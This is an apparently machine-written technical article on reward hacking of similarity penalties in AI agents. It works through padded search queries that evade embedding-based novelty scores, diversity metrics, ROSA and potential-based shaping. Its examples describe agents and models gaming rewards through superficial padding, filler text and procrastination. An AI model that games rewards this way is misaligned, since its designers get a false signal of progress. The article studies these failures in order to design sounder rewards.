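# Reward hacking of novelty and diversity penalties in AI agents

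## What a similarity penalty is and how an agent can satisfy it without changing what it does

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or pressing the buttons of a video game. Many agents run on large language models and act by writing text. Agents often repeat themselves, and designers may discourage this with a similarity penalty, a deduction from the agent's reward that grows as an action becomes more similar to earlier ones. The penalty depends on a computable measure of similarity, and an agent can lower its measured similarity while still doing the same thing. For example, a search agent can add a few stray words to its last query, and many measures will count the query as new even though the agent is still searching for the same thing.

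### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation (a search result, an error message, the next screen of a game), and a reward function scores what happened. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour with high scores becomes more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. A common algorithm for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper), scores each one, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides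 the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers that scored above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

Designers seldom have a formula for what they want, so they train agents on a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for it. The owner of a cleaning robot wants everything where it belongs, but if the reward measures visible clutter, the robot can score well by hiding things under the table. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring well on a proxy reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to compression, meaning that a simple score gives the same value to very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, and training drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. The paper uses the term only when the proxy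 rises while the true objective gets worse. The broader definition fits penalties on repetition better, because a repeat padded to look different may be no worse than a plain one and still earn a reward meant for something else.

### Why designers penalise repetition

The simplest reason to penalize similarity is that agents get stuck repeating themselves. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model called the same tool with the same arguments at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its samples, often shortly before it gave up. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly tried to read a file that did not exist. Training can encourage this repetition. According to *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model trained only on whether its answers are right or wrong may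 start guessing blindly and repeat the same guess, so the paper adds a penalty that is largest when all of the model's answers are identical.

A second worry is that models give a narrow range of answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that language models give much the same few replies to open questions, whether one model answers many times or many models answer once. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of that evidence, but they also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models compared it to a river. It is unknown whether people would do much better. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human writers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Reinforcement learning can narrow answers further.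 Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to find prompts that make another misbehave. They note that ordinary reinforcement learning on this task ends in nearly identical prompts, because the model can keep earning the reward by repeating one success.

When the task reward is rare or missing, an agent has little or nothing to learn from, so designers add an intrinsic reward, which is given for exploration itself. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed agents in old video games and rewarded them only for reaching screens unlike those they had seen before. The agents regularly discovered the games' special mechanics this way.

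### The basic formula

In its simplest form the reward for an action at step t is

R(t) = r(t) − λ × max sim(a(t), a(i)), with the maximum over all earlier steps i < t.

Here r(t) is the task reward, a(t) is the current action, sim is a similarity measure that usually runs from 0 to 1, and λ is a weight that sets how much repetition lowers the reward. The penalty depends only on the most similar earlier action. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) used the same idea in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* to rank search results by both relevance to the query and novelty relative to the documents already chosen. Their documents were fixed, but an agent in training writes its own actions, and training adjusts how it writes them to score better under the formula.

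Some designs add a bonus of 1 minus the highest similarity instead of deducting the similarity. The two differ by a constant at every step, and rewards add up over a rollout, so the bonus slightly rewards each extra action while the deduction slightly penalizes it. *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) subtracts a weight times a count of repeated errors, which penalizes a model only for mistakes it has made before.

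The formula above measures novelty, meaning difference from what came before. Diversity is difference among the members of one set, such as several answers to the same question, regardless of order. *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) included a diversity penalty in the reward for a web-search agent. Each run earned 1 if it was correct and correctly formatted and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 times the average similarity over all pairs of queries in the run. With the penalty, accuracy late in training was higher and the agent made roughly 14% fewer tool calls. But a diversity score based on average similarity can differ sharply from a novelty score based on maximum similarity. If an agent makes four queries, two identical and the others unrelated to anything, one pair in six has similarity 1 and the rest have 0. The average is 0.17, which is a good diversity score, but the repeated query has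 a maximum similarity of 1, the worst possible novelty score.

A novelty score also depends on which past experiences it is measured against. Ashok and colleagues emptied the memory of seen screens at the start of every game episode, and their agents often learned a single route to one rewarding event, such as entering a new map, which counted as new again in every episode. To remedy this, they trained later generations of agents with the earlier generations' screens already in memory.

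### Ways to measure similarity, and things to measure it on

The crudest measure of similarity is an exact match. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reduces each tool call to a short fingerprint of its name and arguments. If the same fingerprint appears three times in the last 20 calls, the system warns the agent and skips the call. This safeguard operates while the agent is in use, but the same test also appears in training. *SAGE* (2025) trains a model to rewrite search queries. The model soon learned to copy the original query, which already scored well, so the designers deducted a fixed amount whenever the output was identical to the input. If the comparison is strict, changing one character is enough to avoid a match.

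Overlap measures count shared words or word sequences. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026), an agent for spotting manipulated media, receives a penalty equal to the share of three-word sequences in its text that are repeats. DeepDive uses Jaccard similarity, the number of words two queries share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Adding three irrelevant words to a three-word query lowers its Jaccard similarity to the original to 0.5 (3/6), and replacing every word with a synonym lowers it to 0.

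Embeddings are meant to catch synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, image or state, so that similar items get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To compute it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 for arrows pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

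A designer can also have a second language model judge novelty. In one experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI system proposed research methods, and a judging model with web search had to rate a proposal's surprise above 60 before the system could try it out. The rating was a filter, not part of the reward. But the system could resubmit without limit, so a proposal could eventually pass because the judge overrated it.

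The obvious thing for these measures to compare is the text of the action, but designers can also compare the state of the environment after the action or the observation that the agent receives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends one check for identical tool calls and another for a state that has not changed in several steps. A slightly altered call passes the first check, but the second will catch it if the state stays the same. Ashok and colleagues computed novelty from observations for their video-game agents. Their program compresses each screen into a short list of numbers and gives a reward of 1 minus the highest cosine similarity to any screen in memory. *StepSearch* (2025) rewards each search for the information it gains and deducts for redundancy, computing both from the documents returned. Adding stray words to a query therefore doesn't increase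 the reward, provided the search engine returns the same pages.

Measuring the similarity of observations also has problems. In tests with four retrieval systems, *ITER* (2026) found that on average 54.9% of the documents an agent had opened turned up again in a later search. The paper cautions that recurrence alone does not prove redundancy, because a page may also answer a later question. Observations can also keep changing without conveying anything useful, as with television static, a well-known trap for curiosity-driven agents.

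### A padded query

Suppose a search agent's first query has the embedding (1, 0) (real embeddings are far longer). The agent then repeats the query with irrelevant words added, which changes its embedding to about (0.71, 0.71). The search engine ignores the extra words and returns the same pages, but the cosine similarity to the first query falls from 1 to 0.71. A different query on the same topic, which might find new pages, has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a similarity of 0.8, so it is scored as more similar to the first query than the padded repeat is.

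This example uses DeepDive's weight of 0.1 and three hypothetical rollouts that differ only in the second query. All three reach the right answer, so each has a task reward of 1. The last column gives the score after GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Second query | Similarity to the first | Reward | Score within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 1.00 | 0.900 | −1.34 |
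| Different query, same topic | 0.80 | 0.920 | +0.29 |
| Same query, padded | 0.71 | 0.929 | +1.05 |

Training would raise the probability of the padded query most. Reducing the penalty's weight would not help here, because it shrinks the gaps between the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, leaving the last column unchanged. A difference in task reward does help. With a weight of 0.1, a rollout that finds the answer earns at least 0.9 and one that fails earns at most 0, so an honest query that succeeds where the padded one fails earns much more reward. The problem arises in groups where every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, because then only the penalty separates their rewards.

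If the agent pads its third query with different irrelevant words that point in a new direction of the embedding space, the query's similarity to the first is again 0.71, and its similarity to the second is 0.5. The maximum stays at 0.71 however often the agent repeats the search, as long as it uses new padding each time.

A similarity of 0.8 for honest variation is ordinary, at least for answers to open questions. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Answers to unrelated prompts scored about 0.11. Much of a high score therefore comes from sharing a topic, a language and a format, which an agent on a single task can hardly avoid. Schaeffer and colleagues raise the same objection to Jiang and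 colleagues, who found that the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to one open question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases and took this as a sign of repetition. Some of it probably was repetition, because the pairs in that study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The 0.71 for padding is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the embedding model and the words added, though Beutel and colleagues found that their model could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

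### When a change is superficial

Superficial variation is a change that lowers measured similarity without reducing the kind of sameness the designer cared about. Whether a change is superficial therefore depends on the designer's purpose. When an agent is looking up a fact, rewording a query is superficial if the same pages come back. When a model's whole job is to rewrite queries, as in SAGE, the designers want different wordings because a search engine may respond to one phrasing and not to another.

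Beutel and colleagues went further and targeted style. Their prompts already had varied goals but used similar tactics. For example, two prompts on different subjects would both ask for a satirical opinion piece. So they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal and computed similarity on the rest, which meant that only changes in style were rewarded. A designer who wanted new subjects would instead keep the part that reflected the goal. In their test on instructions hidden in web pages and tool results, the style-diversity score rose from 0.50 to 0.62.

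When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of the spread of the answers' embeddings more than tripled. The effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. That count is also uncertain because more of the answers fitted no single idea. The result might satisfy someone who wanted fresh imagery, but someone who wanted more ideas would gain little.

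Repetition is sometimes correct, as when an agent describes an unchanged scene twice and should give the same description both times. *VAGEN* (2025) accordingly deducts 0.1 only when a response is both repetitive and wrong. A quality gate instead grants diversity reward only to outputs that pass a test of correctness or quality. The gate excludes nonsense, but a padded query that finds the right page still passes.

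### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the problem in five ways, and each can settle something different.

- Mathematics can establish that a score has a cheap maximum, or that a certain design removes it, under stated assumptions. Whether training would ever find that maximum is a separate matter.
- Tests of similarity measures take pairs of items whose real relation is known and check the scores. They reveal which changes fool a measure, with no agent involved.
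- Experiments in games and simulators let researchers inspect the whole state and compare what an agent did with what it earned. The worlds are small, and the results may not carry over to text.
- Training runs with language models and tool-using agents show what optimisation finds in practice. They are expensive, and researchers often judge the outcome with the same sort of score they trained on.
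- Audits of systems that search for new ideas compare the output with earlier work. They can expose an old idea in new words, though they rarely reveal whether the reward caused it.

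## What can be proved about optimising novelty and diversity scores

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, usually by giving each one a probability. Training changes the policy to try to raise a proxy reward, and designers want to know whether a change that raises the proxy can make the agent worse at achieving the true goal. The answer depends on the proxy and the true goal, not on the training algorithm, so designers can often work it out mathematically before training.

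### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. Let J_proxy(π) be the average total proxy reward of a policy π, and J_true(π) the average total of what the designer wants. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In one example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms the robot could clean scores higher than another set that the owner would prefer.

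The padded query meets the definition if the designer wants new pages. The proxy scores it higher than a different query on the same topic, even though the different query is more likely to find new pages. Scoring the padded query above an exact repeat is not a reversal, because neither finds anything new.

A novelty bonus can still be hacked even if padding always scores below an honest new search. Suppose the bonus gives 0 for a repeat, 0.29 for a padded repeat and 0.5 for a new search, while the true values are 0, 0 and 1. A policy that makes a new search half the time and repeats itself otherwise averages 0.25 on the bonus and 0.5 in true value. A policy that always pads averages 0.29 on the bonus and 0 in true value, so the bonus ranks the worse policy higher. This can happen whenever padding gets a positive score, because a policy that makes honest new searches rarely enough will score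 below one that always pads.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version, in which policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities. A proxy is then hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two non-constant linear functions must rank all policies the same way if no change in policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

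The theorem assumes finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A similarity penalty also depends on earlier actions, but one can treat the whole record of the rollout so far as the state. The number of states stays finite if rollouts and texts have a maximum length. The theorem does not cover scores that compare several rollouts with each other, because they are not linear in how often the policy produces each rollout. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice.

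*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training image generators, uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than a reference policy, such as the model before training. Under this definition, an agent that learns to pad its queries but still finds as much as before has not hacked the proxy.

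### Why the cheaper change wins

A little algebra shows when an agent has a reason to pad. Suppose an embedding has two blocks of numbers, one for content and one for wording. Let c be the content block's share of the embedding's squared length and w = 1 − c the wording block's share, the same for every action. The cosine similarity of two actions is then

sim = c × sim_content + w × sim_wording.

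Let x be the agent's change of content (1 − sim_content) and y its change of wording (1 − sim_wording). With a weight of λ, these changes reduce the similarity penalty by λ(cx + wy). They may also cost something in lost task reward, say k_c per unit of content and k_w per unit of wording. The agent's net gain is

(λc − k_c)x + (λw − k_w)y.

Changing the wording increases the objective when the weight λ exceeds k_w/w, and changing the content increases it when λ exceeds k_c/c. When λ is above the first threshold but below the second, the best policy changes the wording as much as it can and leaves the content alone.

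Take c = 0.7 and w = 0.3, so that entirely new wording around the same content has a similarity of 0.7, close to that of the padded query. Suppose padding lowers the task reward by 0.001, because the search engine ignores it, and a new subject lowers it by 0.2, because the new search is less likely to find the answer. The threshold weights are then 0.003 for padding and 0.29 for a new subject. At DeepDive's weight of 0.1, padding raises the total reward by 0.029 and changing the subject lowers it by 0.13. At a weight of 0.3, the agent changes its subject, giving up 0.2 of task reward to avoid 0.21 of penalty, but it still pads. With these values, no weight produces new content without padding.

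Real embeddings do not split this neatly, and the reward lost by making a change is seldom proportional to the size of the change. The argument still holds if just one worthless change reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the rest of the reward. Some changes are also easier to discover than others. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the agent tries, so a change that the model already makes often, such as rephrasing, is easy to discover.

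The algebra also gives the condition that a similarity measure has to meet. It has two parts:

- If two actions are the same for the designer's purpose, replacing one with the other leaves every similarity score unchanged.
- If two actions differ in a way that matters, their similarity is less than 1.

Passing only one test is not enough. A measure that gives every pair a score of 1 passes the first test and fails the second, while an exact-match check does the opposite. In the algebra, the first test means w = 0. Beutel and colleagues were aiming for this when they removed the part of each embedding that they did not want to reward. If a designer cannot get w to 0, it is enough that every worthless change loses more reward than it gains. A length penalty, for example, would reduce the reward for padding but not for swapping in synonyms.

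A measure that passes both tests no longer rewards padding, but it can still be hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. It may give two new searches the same novelty score when one is worth far more than the other.

### Scoring a whole set

Designers who want a varied set of answers need one number for the whole set. The obvious choice is the mean cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) over all pairs of answers. Another is the mean distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour.

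*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant of the similarity matrix, a square table of the similarities between all pairs of answers. This determinant equals the squared volume of the box that the answers' embeddings span. For two answers with similarity s, it is 1 − s². If any embedding is a linear combination of the others, the box is flat and the determinant is 0.

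The Vendi score uses the same matrix, divided by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of this scaled matrix add up to 1, and each measures how much of the set lies along one of several perpendicular directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy. It ranges from 1, when all the answers lie along one direction, to the number of answers, when all of them are perpendicular, so it can be read as an effective number of different answers.

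These scores disagree even about sets of four embeddings of length 1:

| Set of four | Mean pairwise distance | Mean distance to nearest neighbour | Determinant | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two opposite pairs of identical vectors | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three perpendicular vectors, one of them repeated | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Four perpendicular vectors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 4 |
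| One answer with four different paddings | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 2.18 |

A set of two opposite pairs of unit vectors has a higher mean pairwise distance than four perpendicular ones, and no set of four can have a higher one. If S is the sum of the six pairwise similarities, the sum of the four vectors has squared length 4 + 2S. A squared length cannot be negative, so S is at least −2, the mean similarity is at least −1/3 and the mean distance is at most 4/3, or about 1.33. A set with only two different members reaches this maximum if they are opposite and each appears twice.

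This exact failure needs embeddings that point in opposite directions, which may be rare for text, because even unrelated answers had a slightly positive similarity in the data of Schaeffer and colleagues. If no similarity can fall below 0, two pairs score at most 0.67, which is lower than the score of four perpendicular vectors. Still, Chen and colleagues found that a city recommendation model trained on mean pairwise distance mostly recommended just two cities.

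The nearest-neighbour distance and the determinant both give the two pairs 0. The Vendi score gives them 1, because opposite vectors lie along one line. With a similarity measure that gives opposites 0, the score would be 2, which is closer to what most people would say. A single repeat makes the determinant 0 however varied the rest of the set is, and the logarithm of 0, which would go into the reward, is minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix before taking the determinant. The logarithm is then 1.61 for four identical vectors, 2.48 for three perpendicular vectors and a repeat of one of them, and 2.77 for four perpendicular vectors.

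The last row of the table shows the padding problem again. A model gives the same answer four times, each time with different irrelevant text, and the content share is 0.7, so every pair has a similarity of 0.7. The determinant rises from 0 to 0.08, and the Vendi score is above 2 even though there is only one distinct answer. In the version with the added 1s, the logarithm is 2.20, about halfway between the values for four identical answers and four perpendicular ones. If the irrelevant text is long enough to dominate the embeddings, and each piece points in its own direction, the determinant approaches 1 and the Vendi score approaches 4.

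Better ways to combine similarities therefore deal with clusters but not superficial variation, because they all take the similarities as given. Objectives that reward a set of skills for being distinguishable have the same weakness, since any detectable difference can earn the reward.

### Multiplying or adding

Designers who want answers to be both good and varied have to combine a quality score with a diversity score. In GARDO, He and colleagues multiply the two. For each prompt, GARDO generates a group of images and computes the usual GRPO score within the group. If an image scores above the group's average, GARDO multiplies its score by the cosine distance to the nearest other image in the group, measured on embeddings from a vision model. Scores below the average stay as they are. According to He and colleagues, multiplying avoids having to balance two scales against each other, and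 restricting it to above-average images means that a bad image cannot raise its score by being unusual.

They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, together with a penalty on images whose reward is suspiciously high compared with the ratings of two other reward models. On a benchmark of complex prompts, the diversity rule raised the diversity score from 19.98 to 24.95, and the task score was 0.95 with or without it. Ordinary GRPO had reduced diversity from 21.84 to 15.6. On a text-rendering task, the rule raised diversity from 19.89 to 21.60. The diversity score is itself a mean cosine distance between embeddings, so it is not an independent check on whether people would find the images more varied.

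Multiplying by the diversity factor after GRPO has subtracted the average reward has an advantage that He and colleagues do not mention. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the scores are 0 and stay 0 whatever the diversity factor is. With a subtracted penalty, padding alone determines the scores in these groups. Padding can still raise an answer's score under multiplication when the group contains both right and wrong answers. If two of four answers are right, they score +1 each, and nearest-neighbour distances of 0.1 and 0.3 reduce those scores to 0.1 and 0.3. If the second answer owed its greater distance to irrelevant text, it would still get three times the credit of the first.

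GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that multiplying reward by a diversity score, or adding the two, can rank poor policies above good ones. They simulated a choice among three actions, where A and B earn 1 and C earns 0. They drew four actions at a time from a policy and measured each action's diversity as the share of the other three draws that differed from it. One version multiplied the reward by this share, and the other added the share, times a weight, to the reward. They tested about 5,000 policies, averaging the scores over up to 100,000 sets of four draws.

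Their alternative, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), replaces the single reward function with several and has no diversity score. In this example, one function rewards only A and the other rewards only B. ROSA takes the best result among the four draws for each function, then averages these results over the functions. After the first A, another A doesn't raise the average, but the first B does.

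The formulas are simple enough to work out the averages exactly:

| Policy | Average reward | Multiplied | Added, weight 0.2 | Added, weight 2 | ROSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| Half A, half B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| A third each | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Half A, half C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.47 |

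The multiplied score ranks a policy that is wrong half the time above one that is never wrong but picks A 90% of the time. A policy can even be wrong almost every time and still beat one that always picks A. For example, a policy that picks C 90% of the time scores 0.09, which is enough. The best policy under this score is still the desired one, which picks A half the time and B half the time. But if the designer instead multiplies the average reward of the whole set by the average distance within it, the best policy picks C about 9% of the time.

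Adding the diversity term does less damage if its weight is small. Here the term is at most two thirds of the weight, so with a weight of 0.2 the score cannot favour a policy over one whose average reward is more than 0.13 higher. With a weight of 2, the best policy picks C one time in six. GX-Chen and colleagues reasonably object that the weight needs careful tuning.

ROSA also does not fully do what its paper claims. GX-Chen and colleagues say that, of the methods they compare, only ROSA ranks suboptimal policies correctly, and they criticise the others because a policy with lower average reward can score higher by being more diverse. But under ROSA, picking each action a third of the time scores 0.80, while always picking A, which has a higher average reward, scores 0.50. However, moving probability from C to A or B never lowers the ROSA score, so training on it does not favour keeping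 C. The multiplied score lacks this property, because going from 60% A and 40% C to 70% A and 30% C lowers it from 0.24 to 0.21. The added score has the property in this example for weights up to 0.5.

The simulations also leave out GARDO's rule, which changes the training update rather than the reward. An action that earns 0 can never score above its group's average, so GARDO would not reinforce C.

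### What ROSA needs to know

GX-Chen and colleagues proved that if each reward function gives a reward for exactly one answer, and all the functions are equally likely, the best ROSA policy gives each of those answers the same probability. This holds for two or more draws. Unequal weights shift the probabilities predictably. With two reward functions weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the best policy gives their answers probabilities of 70% and 30% if training uses two draws, and 57% and 43% if it uses four.

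Another experiment tested ROSA on a task where a single average reward fails. A small model had to output numbers under two opposite rewards, one for matching the parity (odd or even) of the last number in the prompt and one for not matching it. The two rewards cancel out on average, and neither ordinary training nor training with a multiplied diversity bonus learned anything. ROSA learned to produce both kinds of answer. In another test, a panel of eight judges scored answers to mathematics problems, and only six, three or one of them had the right solution, depending on the version of the test. ROSA held up better than ordinary training and two methods that trust the panel less when its judges disagree.

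The experiment closest to the padding problem trained a small Gemma model (Google's open model family) to give mathematical answers of different lengths. It used four reward functions, each of which rewarded correct answers within one length range, from under 400 characters to more than 4,000. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was right as often. In the paper's pair of examples, the long answer solves the problem in the same two steps as the short one, then repeats them and adds general remarks on why complex numbers matter, although the rationale for long answers was that they can teach more.

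The theorem therefore assumes a list of the differences that count. If the list separates answers by length, the model can satisfy it by adding filler. If it treats two padded versions of the same answer as different, the best policy produces both equally often. A designer who can write a good list doesn't need a similarity measure, but writing the list takes the same knowledge as building a measure that ignores worthless changes.

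### Bonuses that cancel out

Another line of work tries to make a bonus harmless by making sure that it adds up to nothing. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell studied hints that speed up learning, such as a small reward for getting closer to a goal. Careless hints invite hacking. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Ng, Harada and Russell's solution was to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay

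F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The sum of these shaping rewards over a rollout of N steps, each discounted to the start, is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0), because all the potentials in between cancel. The agent cannot influence the potential of its starting state, so if the final potential is 0, the shaping rewards change every policy's total by the same amount and the best policies stay the best. An agent that goes round in a circle returns to the same potential and gains nothing. If the final potential is not 0, no later step takes it back, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this can change which policy is best.

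A novelty bonus does not fit this theorem as it stands, because the theorem's potential depends only on the state, while the bonus also depends on what the agent did before and shrinks with every visit. But *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a potential that depends on all the states visited so far and keeps the guarantee, because the added reward is still only a difference in potential. An ordinary novelty bonus instead adds reward for each new thing and never subtracts that reward later.

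The simplest method from Forbes and colleagues gives the agent its novelty bonuses as usual until the last step, when it deducts their sum. Without discounting (γ = 1), bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 lead to a final deduction of 1.0. Forbes and colleagues prove that this leaves the set of best policies unchanged as long as no bonus depends on actions the agent has yet to take, a condition that most exploration bonuses meet. A more general version, Generalized Reward Matching, can deduct each bonus at any time after the agent receives it, as long as it deducts each exactly once. They also prove that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies can be written in this form.

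Under such a scheme, neither padding nor honest novelty adds to the total reward. The scheme is fine if novelty is a means of finding a reward elsewhere, as in a maze with one distant goal, but useless if the designer wants the finished agent to give varied answers. The bonus also has no effect in an algorithm like GRPO when it scores each rollout only by its total reward, because the bonus cancels out in that total.

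*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has this problem but does not mention it. Its method, DIVER, uses the diversity of a partly written answer as the potential, and the paper states a theorem that this leaves the best policies unchanged. But DIVER does not set the final potential to 0. By the paper's own calculation, the added rewards sum to the discounted diversity of the finished answer, which makes them an ordinary diversity bonus. Two correct answers that differ in diversity get the same original reward but different new rewards, so the theorem fails for any positive weight on the bonus. Setting the final potential to 0 would make the theorem hold, but it would also remove the bonus. In practice DIVER relies on other safeguards. It caps the bonus, reduces its weight during training and gives it only to correct answers. When Hu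 and colleagues gave it to all answers, the model wrote longer and longer ones.

### What happens before the optimum

A theorem about the best policy describes the result of training only if training finds that policy. Until then, the agent learns from rewards as they arrive, so a bonus looks like a gain even if a later step will cancel it. Forbes and colleagues use this effect deliberately. They deduct all the bonuses at the last step, which makes it hard for the agent to learn that novelty earns no net reward, so it keeps exploring. For the same reason, an agent that has found a way to fake novelty will keep faking it until it learns to connect the deduction with the earlier bonuses. If training stops before then, the trained policy will still game the bonus.

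In an experiment by Forbes and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal to receive a reward of 1. It also received a bonus of α divided by the number of its visits to the current position. Waiting one step on a tile delays the goal reward, which lowers its discounted value by about 1 − γ, but adds a bonus of α/(n + 1) if the agent has already been there n times. With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, the loss is about 0.005, so the agent gains by waiting on any tile it has visited up to three times. The researchers call this procrastination.

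After 10 million steps of training with these settings, agents with the plain bonus took 62.0 steps on average to finish. Deducting each bonus one step later reduced this to 37.5, and deducting it ten steps later reduced it to 38.0. Deducting all the bonuses at the end gave 51.2 in a version that first subtracts the average bonus from each one. Without that subtraction, the agents never learned the task and used nearly all of the 640 steps allowed, as did agents with no bonus. According to the theorems, all the corrected bonuses have the same best policies, but the agents trained with them ranged from nearly ideal to useless.

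*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a guarantee for potentials that stay bounded and only rise during training. For any chosen distance from the best true reward, there is a training step after which the agent comes within that distance. This guarantee has the same gap, because it does not specify how late that step is.

In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) trained agents in four grid worlds with three kinds of exploration bonus, with and without a correction called Generalized Reward Matching. They measured how far the places each agent visited differed from those visited by an agent trained without a bonus, on a scale from 0 to 2. The correction should have reduced these differences if it restored the original behaviour, but it reduced them in five of the twelve comparisons and increased them in seven.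 With the correction, the differences still ranged from 0.32 to 0.79. Some of this may be harmless, since a grid often has several equally short routes, and the agents without a bonus did not always learn the task themselves.

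## Tests of whether similarity scores match the differences people recognise

Before training an agent, researchers can check whether a similarity measure ignores worthless changes and responds to the ones that matter. Most do this by comparing its scores with people's judgements.

### The same content in different words

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) describes a test that separates differences in content from differences in form. Crowdworkers wrote five responses to the same context, making them as different as possible in content and structure. Each worker then picked one response and rephrased it five times, keeping the content the same. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a set with varied content included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a set with uniform content included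 "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

Tevet and Berant collected 200 sets for each of three tasks, half with high content diversity and half with low. Both kinds of set vary in form, so a metric has to detect content to tell them apart. They found the cut-off on each metric that best separated the two kinds. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Metric | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
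|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct word sequences | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence embedding | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Counting distinct word sequences did much better in another of Tevet and Berant's tests, which varied a language model's temperature. This setting controls how random the model's word choices are. For replies, the count had a rank correlation of 0.89 with temperature, against 0.81 for human ratings. (A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes form. A researcher who checks a diversity metric only against temperature can therefore choose one that rewards rewording.

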